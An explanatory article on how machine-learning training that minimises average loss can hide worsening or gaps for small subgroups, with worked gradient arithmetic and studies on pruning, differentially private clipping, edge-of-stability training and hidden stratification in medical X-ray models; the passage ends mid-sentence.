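# Detecting Subgroup Failures Hidden by Average Training Objectives in Machine Learning

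## Average loss, groups and per-example gradients

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into a prediction. To train a model, engineers usually collect many examples, measure the model's error on each one, and have a computer adjust the parameters to lower the mean error. The mean can fall while the errors on a small part of the data grow, because that part contributes little to the mean. Two broad ways to look for such failures are to test the model separately on different kinds of input and to examine, for each training example, the parameter change that would reduce its error.

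### Loss, targets and the average

The loss on an example is a number that measures how wrong the model is on it. It depends on the parameters θ, the input x, and the training target y, which is the label or reward used in training. Ghosh, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory*, name two standard choices. Squared loss, used for predicting a quantity, is half the square of the difference between prediction and target. Cross-entropy, used for choosing among categories, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.5 when that probability is 0.61 and about 2 when it is 0.135.

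The training target can differ from the truth. A hospital record may contain the wrong diagnosis, or developers may use a quantity they can measure in place of one they can't. In both cases, the loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the target.

With n training examples and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i, the average loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) · (ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)).

The average loss over the training examples is also called the empirical risk. Developers mostly care about the average loss on future inputs, which they can't compute in advance. The average loss on a random sample from the same source is an unbiased estimate of it. But both are averages, so even a perfect estimate would not measure any group's loss separately. When a training procedure increases an average reward, the loss is the negative of the reward.

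### Gradients and the training step

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which a small parameter change would raise the loss fastest. Its length, the gradient norm, measures how steeply the loss rises in that direction. The per-example gradient gᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ alone. The gradient of L(θ) is the mean of g₁ to gₙ because, as Ghosh and colleagues put it, "the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients".

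Gradient descent moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Computing millions of gradients for every move would cost too much, so the software draws a mini-batch, a small random sample of B examples, and takes the step

new θ = θ − η · (mean of gᵢ over the mini-batch),

where η is the step size. The mini-batch mean equals the full gradient in expectation, and the noise averages out over many steps. *Unbiased Approximate Vector-Jacobian Products for Efficient Backpropagation* (2026) restates a classical guarantee for this procedure: if the loss is smooth enough and the noise has bounded variance, the gradient of the average loss becomes small at some point in a long enough run, down to a floor that depends on the step size and the noise. Every quantity in that guarantee belongs to the average. It promises nothing about any particular part of the data.

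Ordinary training software doesn't keep the per-example gradients either. In *Per-example Gradients*, Roulet and Agarwala (2025) describe the standard pipeline: fetch a mini-batch, compute its mean loss, compute the gradient of that mean, and pass it to an optimizer, which turns the gradient into a parameter change. Each example's contribution stays separate through most of the computation, but the last operation generally adds them up and keeps only the sum.

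### Groups and their losses

A group is any subset of inputs that share a property, whether or not anyone has labelled it: patients over eighty, photographs taken at night, questions in Amharic. Other names for it are subgroup, slice and stratum. The group loss L(θ; G) is the mean of ℓᵢ(θ) over the examples in group G, and the group gradient is the mean of gᵢ over the same examples. The worst-group loss is the highest of the group losses:

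worst-group loss = max over G of L(θ; G).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models to minimise this maximum instead of the average, a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimization). Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a similar measure, the worst-group error, which is the share of wrong answers in the group where that share is highest. Groups may overlap, as do the 16 groups in their dataset of online comments, which are built from eight demographic identities.

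When the groups don't overlap and together cover all the data, a simple identity connects them to the average. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write it for any number of groups; if p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the data, then

L(θ) = p₁ · L(θ; G₁) + p₂ · L(θ; G₂) + …

### A group that makes up 1% of the data

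Suppose a group makes up 1% of the examples, and that the group and the majority both start with a loss of 0.50. During training the majority's loss falls to 0.40 and the group's rises to 2.00. The average was

0.99 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.50

and is now

0.99 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 2.00 = 0.396 + 0.020 = 0.416.

An engineer who watches only the average loss sees it improve by 0.084. If the group had improved as much as everyone else, the average would have reached 0.40. The harm to the group therefore raises the average by only 0.016, and nobody knows in advance to expect 0.40. If the loss is cross-entropy, the probability the model gives the target has fallen from 61% to 13.5% for a typical member of the group.

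The group's loss could rise much further without raising the average. To cancel the majority's gain, the group's loss must rise by 99 times as much as the majority's falls, which here means a rise of 9.9, to 10.4. At that loss the model gives the target a probability of about 1 in 33,000. A concentrated failure is a serious worsening confined to a small group or a few rare inputs, so that the average hardly changes.

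Groups of this size are common in the field's benchmark datasets. In the three that Sagawa and colleagues used, the smallest group made up between 0.7% and 1.2% of the training examples (56 of 4,795, 1,387 of 162,770, and 1,521 of 206,175).

The same weights apply to gradients, so the gradient of a 1% group has a weight of 0.01 in the average gradient. At a mini-batch size of 64, which Roulet and Agarwala use in most of their experiments, about 53% of mini-batches would contain no member of the group. Whether a step harms the group depends on the direction of the group gradient relative to the step, as the next section explains.

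### Gap, worsening and wrong target

A claim that a model "fails" a group may mean that the model does worse on that group than on others (a gap), that it got worse on the group during training (a worsening), or that the group's training targets are wrong. The table uses invented losses, all measured against the training targets, to show that each can occur alone.

| Case | Group's loss, before → after | Others' loss, before → after | Group's targets | Gap at the end | Worsening | Wrong target |
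|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.40 | correct | yes | no | no |
| Lost lead | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.40 | correct | no | yes | no |
| Well-learned mistake | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.40 | wrong | no | no | yes |
| The 1% example | 0.50 → 2.00 | 0.50 → 0.40 | correct | yes | yes | no |

Most of the published evidence concerns gaps in performance. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained standard models on average loss and tested them on new examples. Average accuracy was 97.3% on bird photographs, against 60.0% for the worst group. The corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on celebrity faces, and 82.5% and 65.7% on a language task. Recent work still finds gaps, though their size varies a lot. After ordinary training, Gourabathina and colleagues found 80.0% against 72.1% on intensive-care records, but only 95.1% against 93.3% on a registry of heart patients.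 *InsightBoard* (2026) reports a road-scene object detector that scored 85.2% overall, but 94.8% on one slice (male, daytime) and 59.3% on another (female, night-time). None of these figures shows that a group got worse, because none compares a group with its own earlier score, and a group can fall behind even while it improves.

*CapTrack* (2026) compares language models before and after post-training, the further training that follows the initial training on text. Models whose average change across benchmarks was close to zero often got substantially worse in particular groups of capabilities, most notably robustness, behavioural preferences and consistency over several turns of conversation. These groups are kinds of task rather than kinds of people, but an average can hide declines in either.

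One form of worsening without a gap is what fairness researchers call "levelling down", which means closing a gap by bringing the better-off group down to the level of the worse-off one. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) gives the example of cancer detection, where naively forcing equal detection rates will often mean that some groups have more cancers missed than they otherwise would. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found a related effect in a live system. Meta's tool for evening out who receives certain advertisements improved its compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The cancer example compares the constrained model with the one developers would otherwise have built, not with an earlier version of the same model, so a before-and-after test would catch the harm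 only if somebody had kept the unconstrained model.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case of a wrong training target, a commercial risk score that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find patients with great health needs, but they trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost 5,147 dollars and White patients 4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. About 1,800 dollars less a year was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so a score that predicted cost accurately underestimated Black patients' needs. Removing this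 disparity in health in a simulation raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call a gap in accuracy "performance-affecting" bias and a wrong target with equal accuracy "performance-invariant" bias. They revisited the cost example, measuring how hard each group's data are to learn. Among high-risk patients, Black and White groups differed clearly on this measure when the target was total cost, but showed no detectable difference when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The remedy for an accuracy gap is more or better data, whereas a wrong target needs to be replaced.

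### Labelled groups, unlabelled groups and single inputs

A group's failure is much easier to find when the data records which examples belong to the group. Each example is then a triple (x, y, g), where g is the group, and anyone can compute the group loss. Such labels are expensive. Liu and colleagues point out that, for the comment data, someone has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Their method needs group labels only on a small validation set, which is data held back from training to tune the settings.

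An unlabelled group is present in the data, but nothing records which examples belong to it. In medical imaging, a single disease label may cover a rare and dangerous subtype, which is called hidden stratification. Sometimes nobody could have listed the groups in advance. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the clinically relevant groups changed with new variants, vaccination and treatment.

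Protecting the known groups with group DRO can raise the loss on a group that was left out. The same authors prove that any division of the data into two or more groups contains at least one group for which one of two things is true when group DRO omits it. Either the model from ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, so group DRO need not improve on it, or some model that is optimal for the remaining groups has a higher loss on the omitted group than the ordinary model does. They add that not every omitted group suffers.

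The smallest possible group is a single rare input. Its group loss is the loss on one example, and the test data may contain nothing like it. A high loss could come from the model, an ambiguous input or a wrong target. Language models receive many such inputs, because most facts appear rarely in their training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a fact's expected contribution to the gradient is proportional to its frequency, so rare facts produce sparse, noisy updates that later updates from common data often overwrite. Such overwriting would make performance on those facts worse during training, but most of the evidence in the survey records gaps in performance rather than declines. In one study, for example, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt contained the relevant patient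 characteristics.

### The detection problem

For labelled groups, the obvious way to detect harm that the average loss leaves out is to compute each group's loss at regular intervals during training. With *InsightBoard*, a tool for this kind of monitoring, the gap between the two road-scene slices became visible around epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Group losses computed only on the training data can miss such harm, however. The standard models of Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples correctly but still failed on new ones.

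Without group labels, one can track the model's predictions on each example during training. *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) saved copies of a model during training, recorded the probability that each copy gave to an example's label, and used that record to sort the examples into easy, ambiguous and hard. This method needs no list of sensitive attributes, but it sorts examples by how the model behaves on them, so somebody still has to find out what the hard ones have in common.

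Per-example gradients show how changing each parameter would affect the loss on each example. The average gradient for a parameter can be close to zero because every example's gradient is close to zero, or because large positive and negative gradients cancel. The spread of the individual gradients distinguishes these cases. *PRIME* (2026) compared gradients across groups of users or sites. Its experiments froze trained models that predict clicks on advertisements, computed a gradient for each group, and compared the gradients' directions by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The similarity was 0.23 to 0.37 lower between real groups than between random groups of the same size and click rate. This is decent evidence that the groups would benefit from different parameter changes, but it doesn't show that performance got worse for any group.

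The extra memory and time that such measurements need used to be a strong argument against them, and are now a weaker one. A naive method stores B gradients, each as large as the model. Roulet and Agarwala showed that in transformers, the design behind most language models, the software can often reuse memory that it has already set aside. When they computed the mean of the squared per-example gradients for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, peak memory hardly changed. Some other designs needed up to twice the memory and could take substantially longer to run. *ZEMA* (Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz, 2026) measured the spread of the per-example gradients at every training step. Its direct implementation took 1.59 times as long per step as a standard optimizer, and a better implementation took 4.6% longer than the standard optimizer. To compute group gradients, *R&B* (2025) recovers a layer's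 per-example gradients from a single backward pass and then adds them up by skill.

Wrong targets are harder to detect with any of these methods, because the losses and gradients above are all computed from the training target, whether or not it is right. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the cost-based score by comparing it with diagnoses, laboratory results and blood-pressure readings from the patients' health records, none of which was the training target.

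## How a training step can lower the average loss and raise a group's loss

A training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. Every group's loss depends on the same parameters, so the step can raise the loss of some groups. For a small step, whether a group's loss rises depends on the group's share of the data, the gradient of its loss, and the gradient of the loss on the rest of the data. A larger step can also raise a group's loss by overshooting, and some training methods change the step's direction in a way that disfavors groups with large gradients.

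### The first-order condition

Let p be the group's share of the data, b the group gradient, and a the gradient of the mean loss over everyone else, here called the majority. The average gradient is

g = (1 − p)·a + p·b,

and a step of gradient descent changes the parameters by −η·g. For a small step, the change in any loss is close to the inner product of that loss's gradient with the parameter change. (The inner product of two vectors, written a·b, is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.) Writing |b| for the length of b, this gives

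change in the average loss ≈ −η·|g|²,

change in the group's loss ≈ −η·[(1 − p)(a·b) + p|b|²].

The average loss can't rise to this order of approximation, because |g|² is never negative. The group's loss rises when

(1 − p)(a·b) + p|b|² < 0.

The term p|b|² comes from the group's own examples and always works in the group's favour. The term (1 − p)(a·b) comes from the majority's examples, and it works against the group when a·b is negative, which is gradient conflict. So a small step can't harm a group without conflict. Conflict alone isn't enough, though, since a sufficiently long group gradient outweighs it. Dividing by the two lengths gives the length required. The step helps the group only if

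|b| / |a| > −cos(a, b) × (1 − p) / p.

For a group that makes up 1% of the data and a cosine of −0.3, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 99 = 29.7, so the group's gradient must be about 30 times as long as the majority's before the step lowers the group's loss. The table gives this threshold for other shares and angles.

| Group's share of the data | Cosine −0.1 | Cosine −0.3 | Cosine −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
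| 50% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.7 | 9 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 29.7 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 299.7 | 999 |

Suppose the 1% group's gradient and the majority's both have length 1, with a cosine of −0.3. A step of size 0.01 then lowers the majority's loss by about 0.0099 and raises the group's by about 0.0029. The average loss falls by 0.0097. The harm to the group takes only 0.00003 off the improvement in the average. (How often groups conflict in recent training runs is a matter for a later section.)

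Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, derived the same condition for two classes of unequal size. A small step is sure to lower the smaller class's loss only if 1 + C·cos(a, b) is positive, where C is the ratio of (1 − p)|a| to p|b|. The class's size matters only through its effect on C. Early in training, C is roughly proportional to the class imbalance, but this can change later. A difference in difficulty between equally large classes could have the same effect as a difference in size.

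### Which group loses

A small step can't raise both losses, because their weighted sum falls. In principle the majority's loss could be the one that rises, but this is rare when the imbalance is strong. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) studies the parameter values at which a step on the average loss fails to lower the majority's loss. Assuming that the losses are smooth and that the minority's weighted gradient and curvature are small everywhere, the paper proves that these values lie inside small balls around the points where the gradient of the majority's loss is zero. The balls shrink as the imbalance grows. Everywhere else, a step on the average loss also lowers the majority's loss. The theorem implies that the minority has little influence on the direction of the step there, but not that the minority's loss rises.

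Francazi and colleagues trained a small classifier on two classes with an imbalance of 60 to 1 and tracked each class's recall, the share of its examples that the model labels correctly. Within the first epoch, the majority's recall rose to 1 and the minority's fell to 0. The minority's recall stayed at 0 until the majority's gradient had become small. They called this the "minority initial drop" and found it across several architectures and datasets. The decline is real, but it starts from a low point because an untrained model performs only at chance.

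They then tested whether the difference in gradient lengths caused the drop. They divided each class's gradient by its length before adding the two gradients, which makes C equal to 1. A small enough step then lowers both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The drop disappeared, and after about 200 epochs the model had passed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500. The same correction failed with mini-batches, because each one contains so few minority examples that the direction of their mean gradient is noisy, and dividing by the length doesn't change the direction. Drawing equal numbers of examples from each class for every mini-batch removed the drop.

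The minority usually catches up if training lasts long enough. Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They cut one class from 5,000 images to 50 and counted the epochs until accuracy on the training data reached 90%, both overall and for the small class. The small class needed 450% more epochs than the data as a whole in the smallest network (543,000 parameters) and 145% more in the largest (42 million). On census data, where the minority was women with high incomes (3% of the training set), the minority needed 416% more. In these cases the model learns the minority slowly, and a developer who stops training when overall accuracy looks good will stop before the gap has closed.

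The extra training takes so long because the gradients are small near a solution that fits only the majority. In another experiment, the same researchers trained a network on the majority alone and then continued on all the data, about 3% of which came from the minority. The parameters took 469 epochs to move by only 0.6% of their total length.

### Cancellation at a minimum

At a minimum of the average loss, the average gradient is zero, so

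(1 − p)·a = −p·b.

When the average gradient is zero but the group's gradient is not, the group's and the majority's gradients point in opposite directions, and their lengths are inversely proportional to their shares of the data. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its gradient is 99 times as long as the majority's. For example, if the majority's gradient has length 0.1, the group's has length 9.9.

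The ratio of 99 also means that a short step in the direction that lowers the group's loss fastest would lower it by 99 times as much as it raised the majority's. The average would stay the same, because the majority has 99 times as many members. Many developers would accept that trade if they knew about it, and group DRO, which minimises the worst-group loss, is one way to make it. Cancellation is therefore evidence that the group's loss could be lower, but not that it has risen, since a group can reach this state even if its loss fell the whole time.

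The argument may not apply to a large network, which can fit every training example almost perfectly, leaving all the gradients close to zero with nothing to cancel. The ratio of gradient lengths also holds only for two groups. With three or more, only the weighted sum of the gradients has to be zero, so the gradients of two large groups may cancel each other while a small group's gradient is short.

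### Pruning a trained network

A long group gradient at the end of training becomes a problem when somebody changes the parameters for another reason. One such reason is pruning, which makes a network smaller and cheaper to run by removing the parameters that seem to matter least, usually those closest to zero. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a bound on the loss that pruning can add for a group. If d is the length of the parameter change, then

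added loss of group G ≤ |g_G|·d + ½·λ_G·d² + terms of order d³,

where g_G is the group gradient and λ_G is the largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of greatest curvature. The proof expands the group's loss around the trained parameters. The first-order change is the inner product of the group gradient with the parameter change, and this can't exceed the product of their lengths.

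With the gradient lengths from the example above, the first-order ceiling on the increase in loss is 99 times higher for the 1% group than for the majority. The actual increase may be smaller. To first order, the group's loss doesn't change if the parameter change is perpendicular to the group's gradient, and it falls if the change points against that gradient. Curvature adds to the possible increase for groups whose members the model is unsure about. Tran and colleagues showed that the bound on λ_G grows as predictions approach 50%, where a small change in the parameters can easily turn a right answer into a wrong one.

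Their main experiment used face photographs. They trained an 18-layer network to classify ethnicity and then pruned it, removing increasing percentages of its parameters. The group labelled "White" made up 42% of the data and started with high accuracy and a small gradient norm. Pruning hardly affected its accuracy, which even rose at high pruning rates. The group labelled "Others" made up 7% and started with much lower accuracy and a larger gradient norm. As pruning increased, its accuracy fell drastically from its level before pruning.

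The result fits the theory, but the groups in this experiment were also the labels the network had to predict. A heavily pruned network that answered "White" more often would produce part of this pattern. In another of their experiments, the labels were still ethnicities but the groups were age bands, and ordinary pruning did not widen the gap between the best and worst group. The gap was 17.9 percentage points after removing 30% of the parameters and 13.4 points after removing 90%. Pruning can harm small groups, but group size and gradient norm are not enough to predict which groups it will harm.

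The 13.4-point gap shrank to 5 points when the pruned network was retrained with a constraint that pulls each group's loss towards the average. Overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the better-performing groups got worse.

### Steps that overshoot

The first-order condition treats the loss as a straight slope, which is accurate only for very small steps. Real steps are longer, and the curvature of the loss starts to matter. To second order,

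change in the group's loss ≈ −η·(b·g) + ½·η²·(gᵀH_G g),

where H_G is the group's Hessian and gᵀH_G g measures the curvature of the group's loss along the step. When this curvature is large, the group's loss can rise even though the step starts off in a direction that lowers it.

A training step can lower the average loss and raise a group's loss even in a model with only two parameters, x and y. Suppose the loss is 50x² for a group that makes up 1% of the data and 0.2y² for the majority. The two gradients are always at right angles, so they don't conflict. At x = 0.1 and y = 1.5, the group's loss is 0.50, the majority's is 0.45 and the average is about 0.45. A gradient step on the average loss with a learning rate of 2.5 moves y almost exactly to its best value, 0, but moves x past its best value, also 0, to −0.15. The average loss falls to 0.011 while the group's loss rises to 1.125.

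A second step would multiply the group's loss by 2.25 again. This time the average would rise too, because the majority has almost no loss left to remove. An engineer would see the average loss fall sharply in the first step and then start to rise from a very low level.

### Outlier groups with opposing gradients

Something similar happens in real networks. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step, and recorded the loss on each training image. They selected the images whose loss had risen or fallen most in the latest step and sorted them by eye. The images fell into pairs of small groups, and the two groups in each pair shared a striking feature but needed opposite answers.

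In one pair of groups, every image had a bright blue sky, but one group showed planes and the other showed things that weren't planes. A network at the start of training can't yet tell a bird from a plane, but it responds strongly to large areas of blue. Treating sky as evidence for "plane" is therefore the quickest way to reduce the loss. It also greatly raises the loss on every other image with sky, so the two groups have large gradients that point in opposite directions.

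Early training reaches a balance at which these gradients cancel. As training continues, the network's output becomes more sensitive to its use of the sky, so the curvature in that direction grows and steps of the same size begin to overshoot. One step makes "plane" more likely for every image with sky, and the next makes it less likely. High loss therefore alternates between planes with sky and other things with sky, and the swings get larger. Because these images are a small part of the data, the overall loss barely reflects the swings until they are large enough to make it spike.

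Rosenfeld and Risteski checked this account by feeding the network an image of a single sky-coloured block during training. The class probabilities settled at first and then swung back and forth, mostly along the direction that separates "plane" from the other classes. They found similar pairs of groups in other vision networks and in a language model, where one group had texts with a colon followed by "the" and the other had texts with a colon followed by a line break. The pattern persisted with mini-batches of 128 images but was less regular, because a mini-batch may contain more of one group than the other.

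The evidence for the pattern is good, though the groups have no formal definition and the sorting depended on human judgement. It is less clear whether the swings are harmful. At each step, the loss rose on about half of all training examples, so a rise after a single step is normal and is little evidence about the finished model. The swings may even be useful. In one network, reliance on such features slowly declined while the loss oscillated, but kept growing when the researchers used steps too small to overshoot. The swings do make group losses harder to monitor, because two copies of a model saved one step apart can rank the same two groups in opposite order.

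### The edge of stability

Overshooting is common enough in neural networks that researchers have a name for the regime in which it persists. They call the largest eigenvalue of the average loss's Hessian its sharpness. Along the direction of greatest curvature, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η × sharpness. If η × sharpness is above 2, the distance grows with every step. In practice, sharpness tends to rise during training until

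η × sharpness ≈ 2

and then to hover there. At that value each step lands about as far on the other side of the minimum as it started, and the parameters bounce back and forth without flying off. This is the edge of stability. The average loss still falls over many steps, because the bouncing sets off a slow drift towards parameter values with lower sharpness.

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, asked which examples benefit from this regime. They trained a small network with squared-error loss to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the full training set at every step and a step size of 0.01. They tracked four groups of 50 images each:

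- inliers, which were typical of their class and had correct labels;
- boundary points, whose most similar images were split about evenly between the two classes;
- input-outliers, which were typical images that the researchers had altered to lie far from the rest of the data, with correct labels;
- output-outliers, which were typical images with the wrong label.

When sharpness reached the threshold of 200, the researchers split the run in two. One branch kept the same step size and stayed at the edge of stability. In the other, they halved the step size, which doubled the threshold to 400 and took the branch away from the edge of stability until its sharpness reached the new threshold. The branches were identical until the split, so any later difference came from the change in step size. The researchers compared the branches after equal amounts of step size multiplied by number of steps,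 so that longer steps alone would not give one branch an advantage.

Staying at the edge of stability lowered the loss faster for input-outliers and output-outliers. Inliers and boundary points did better in the branch that left the edge. At the edge, they learned more slowly than they would have with shorter steps, which doesn't mean their loss rose.

A group's gain depended on its gradient pointing along the direction of greatest curvature, where the bouncing takes place, and staying large. To test the role of direction, Kwag and colleagues moved each input-outlier just as far from the rest of the data, but in its own random direction instead of a shared one. The individual gradients then partly cancelled within the group, the group's alignment with the high-curvature direction fell sharply, and most of its advantage disappeared. The advantage therefore depended largely on the group's members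 being unusual in the same way.

They tested the role of gradient length by replacing squared error with cross-entropy. Under squared error, the input-outliers kept large errors throughout training, and therefore long gradients. Under cross-entropy, an example's gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of the label, an effect called saturation. The input-outliers' gradients still pointed in the right direction but became too short to matter. The mislabelled images kept long gradients because the network went on predicting their true class instead of the given label, and they became the only group to benefit.

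A falling group loss can mislead anyone who doesn't check the labels. In this last result, the loss on the mislabelled images fell faster because the network was learning their wrong labels.

It is uncertain how far the findings apply to large models. The trade-off also appeared in two other architectures and with mini-batches of 128, although the group that benefited most sometimes changed. On a different image dataset, it appeared with two or three classes, but with five or ten classes every group did better when training left the regime. The researchers suggest that with many classes, several directions of high curvature compete and no single group dominates. They did not test Adam-style optimizers, which adapt the step size for each parameter. The experiments do show that the step size, which developers usually choose for speed and stability, can change which examples a network learns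 first.

### Clipping each example's gradient

In every case so far, the training step followed the true average gradient or an unbiased estimate of it. Some methods deliberately change that gradient. The best-studied is differentially private training, which limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one person in the training data. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record would change the probability of any given outcome only slightly. The standard algorithm, DPSGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), clips every per-example gradient longer than a fixed limit C, multiplying it by C/|gᵢ| so that its length becomes C. It then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

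Clipping takes most from the examples with the longest gradients, and the first-order condition makes it clear why that can be harmful. Take a 1% group with a cosine of −0.3 to the majority, a majority gradient of length 1 and a group gradient of length 40. Since 40 is more than 29.7, an ordinary step helps the group:

0.99 × (−12) + 0.01 × 1,600 = 4.12.

Now clip every gradient to length 1, and suppose for simplicity that all examples within a group have the same gradient. The majority's contribution stays the same and the group's shrinks to a fortieth:

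0.99 × (−12) + 0.01 × 40 = −11.48.

The sign has changed, so the same step now raises the group's loss. Only the length of the group's gradient had offset the majority's larger number of examples, and clipping reduces that length.

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, measured the effect on images of handwritten digits. They cut the training examples of the digit 8 to 500 and kept 5,958 examples of the digit 2. With private training, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 92.0% on the 2s and from 92.9% to 24.9% on the 8s. Overall accuracy fell from 98.6% to 87.7%, so someone who checked only that figure could easily miss that the model had stopped recognising most 8s.

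A larger group can lose more accuracy than a smaller one. In an American census dataset with about twice as many men as women, private training lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points for men and 2.8 for women. In a Dutch census dataset with almost equal numbers, it lowered accuracy by 15.3 points for men and 4.7 for women, although the ordinary model had been more accurate for men. In both datasets, the group that lost more accuracy had the longer gradients during private training. Xu and colleagues concluded that a small share of the data is one of several causes of long gradients, and that the gradients are the more direct cause of the loss in accuracy.

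Clipping changes both the length and the direction of the average gradient. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the error in length, called magnitude error, from the error in direction, called direction error. A developer can correct magnitude error by changing the step size, but no step size corrects direction error. Direction error can also build up over training, because clipping repeatedly shortens the same groups' gradients.

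To compare them, the researchers trained two digit classifiers without noise, again with few examples of the digit 8. One took steps in the true direction with the clipped length, and the other took steps in the clipped direction with the true length.

| Error in the step | Accuracy on digit 2 | Accuracy on digit 8 | Loss on digit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude only | 99.0% | 93.5% | 0.005 |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% | 0.518 |

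Direction error reduced performance on the common digit by 2.2 points more than magnitude error did, and on the rare digit by 9.4 points more. The experiment is small, but it isolates the cause well because the two models differed only in which part of the clipping error they received.

Accuracy fell much further with the complete algorithm, which includes noise. In the main experiment, it fell from 84.3% to 26.3% on the digit 8 and from 98.0% to 89.0% on the digit 2. The settings evidently differed from those of the two-model comparison, since even ordinary training reached only 84.3% on the digit 8 here, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show how much of the drop came from noise. Noise must account for part of it. Although noise has no preferred direction, it raises a group's expected loss in proportion to the total curvature of that loss, so it also affects some groups more than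 others.

If direction error is the main problem, shrinking all the gradients in a mini-batch by the same factor should help, because it doesn't change the direction of their average. Esipova and colleagues tested a method that does this and clips only the few gradients that are still too long. It gave practically the same privacy guarantee as standard private training, needed no group labels, and raised accuracy on the digit 8 from 26.3% to 65.5%. Accuracy on the digit 2 was 92.0%.

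The same pattern appeared in a task that classified celebrity photographs by gender, where people wearing eyeglasses were the smaller and harder group. Standard private training cut accuracy from 89.7% to 74.0% for people with eyeglasses and from 95.8% to 86.5% for people without. Uniform scaling raised accuracy to 84.5% and 94.2%. In both tasks, the smaller group recovered the most accuracy. Private training with uniform scaling still reduced accuracy more for the smaller group than for the larger one, by 18.8 points against 6.0 for the digits and 5.2 against 1.6 for the photographs.

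## Recorded cases in which the average hid harm to a group

Researchers have recorded averages that hid harm to a group in medical imaging, compressed language models and chatbots trained on user feedback. The imaging studies compare groups within one model, so they show gaps between those groups. The compression studies compare a model with its uncompressed version, so they can show that a group's results got worse after compression. In the feedback experiments, the training target rewards the harm, so the harm improves the average.

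### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

One disease label may hide several subtypes. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or at its edge. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem hidden stratification and measured it in three X-ray datasets. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

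The most serious case concerned pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung. A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax as a whole, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

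About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on cases that a doctor had already found and treated. The model did worst on patients without a drain. They most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

In the other two datasets, the model also performed worse on some groups than on average. On pelvic X-rays, a model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of hip fractures, but only 91.1% of "cervical" fractures (13% of the total) and 90.0% of subtle ones (6%). Both differences were statistically significant, but they rest on few errors, since the model missed only about 12 of 643 fractures, including about 7 of the 81 cervical ones. The limb X-rays show that the affected group can be large. The AUC was 0.91 for abnormal images overall but only 0.76 for degenerative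 joint disease, which made up 43% of them. For images with metal hardware, which made up only 11%, the AUC was 0.98 because hardware is easy to see.

From these results, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues identified four properties of the affected subsets, which can occur together:

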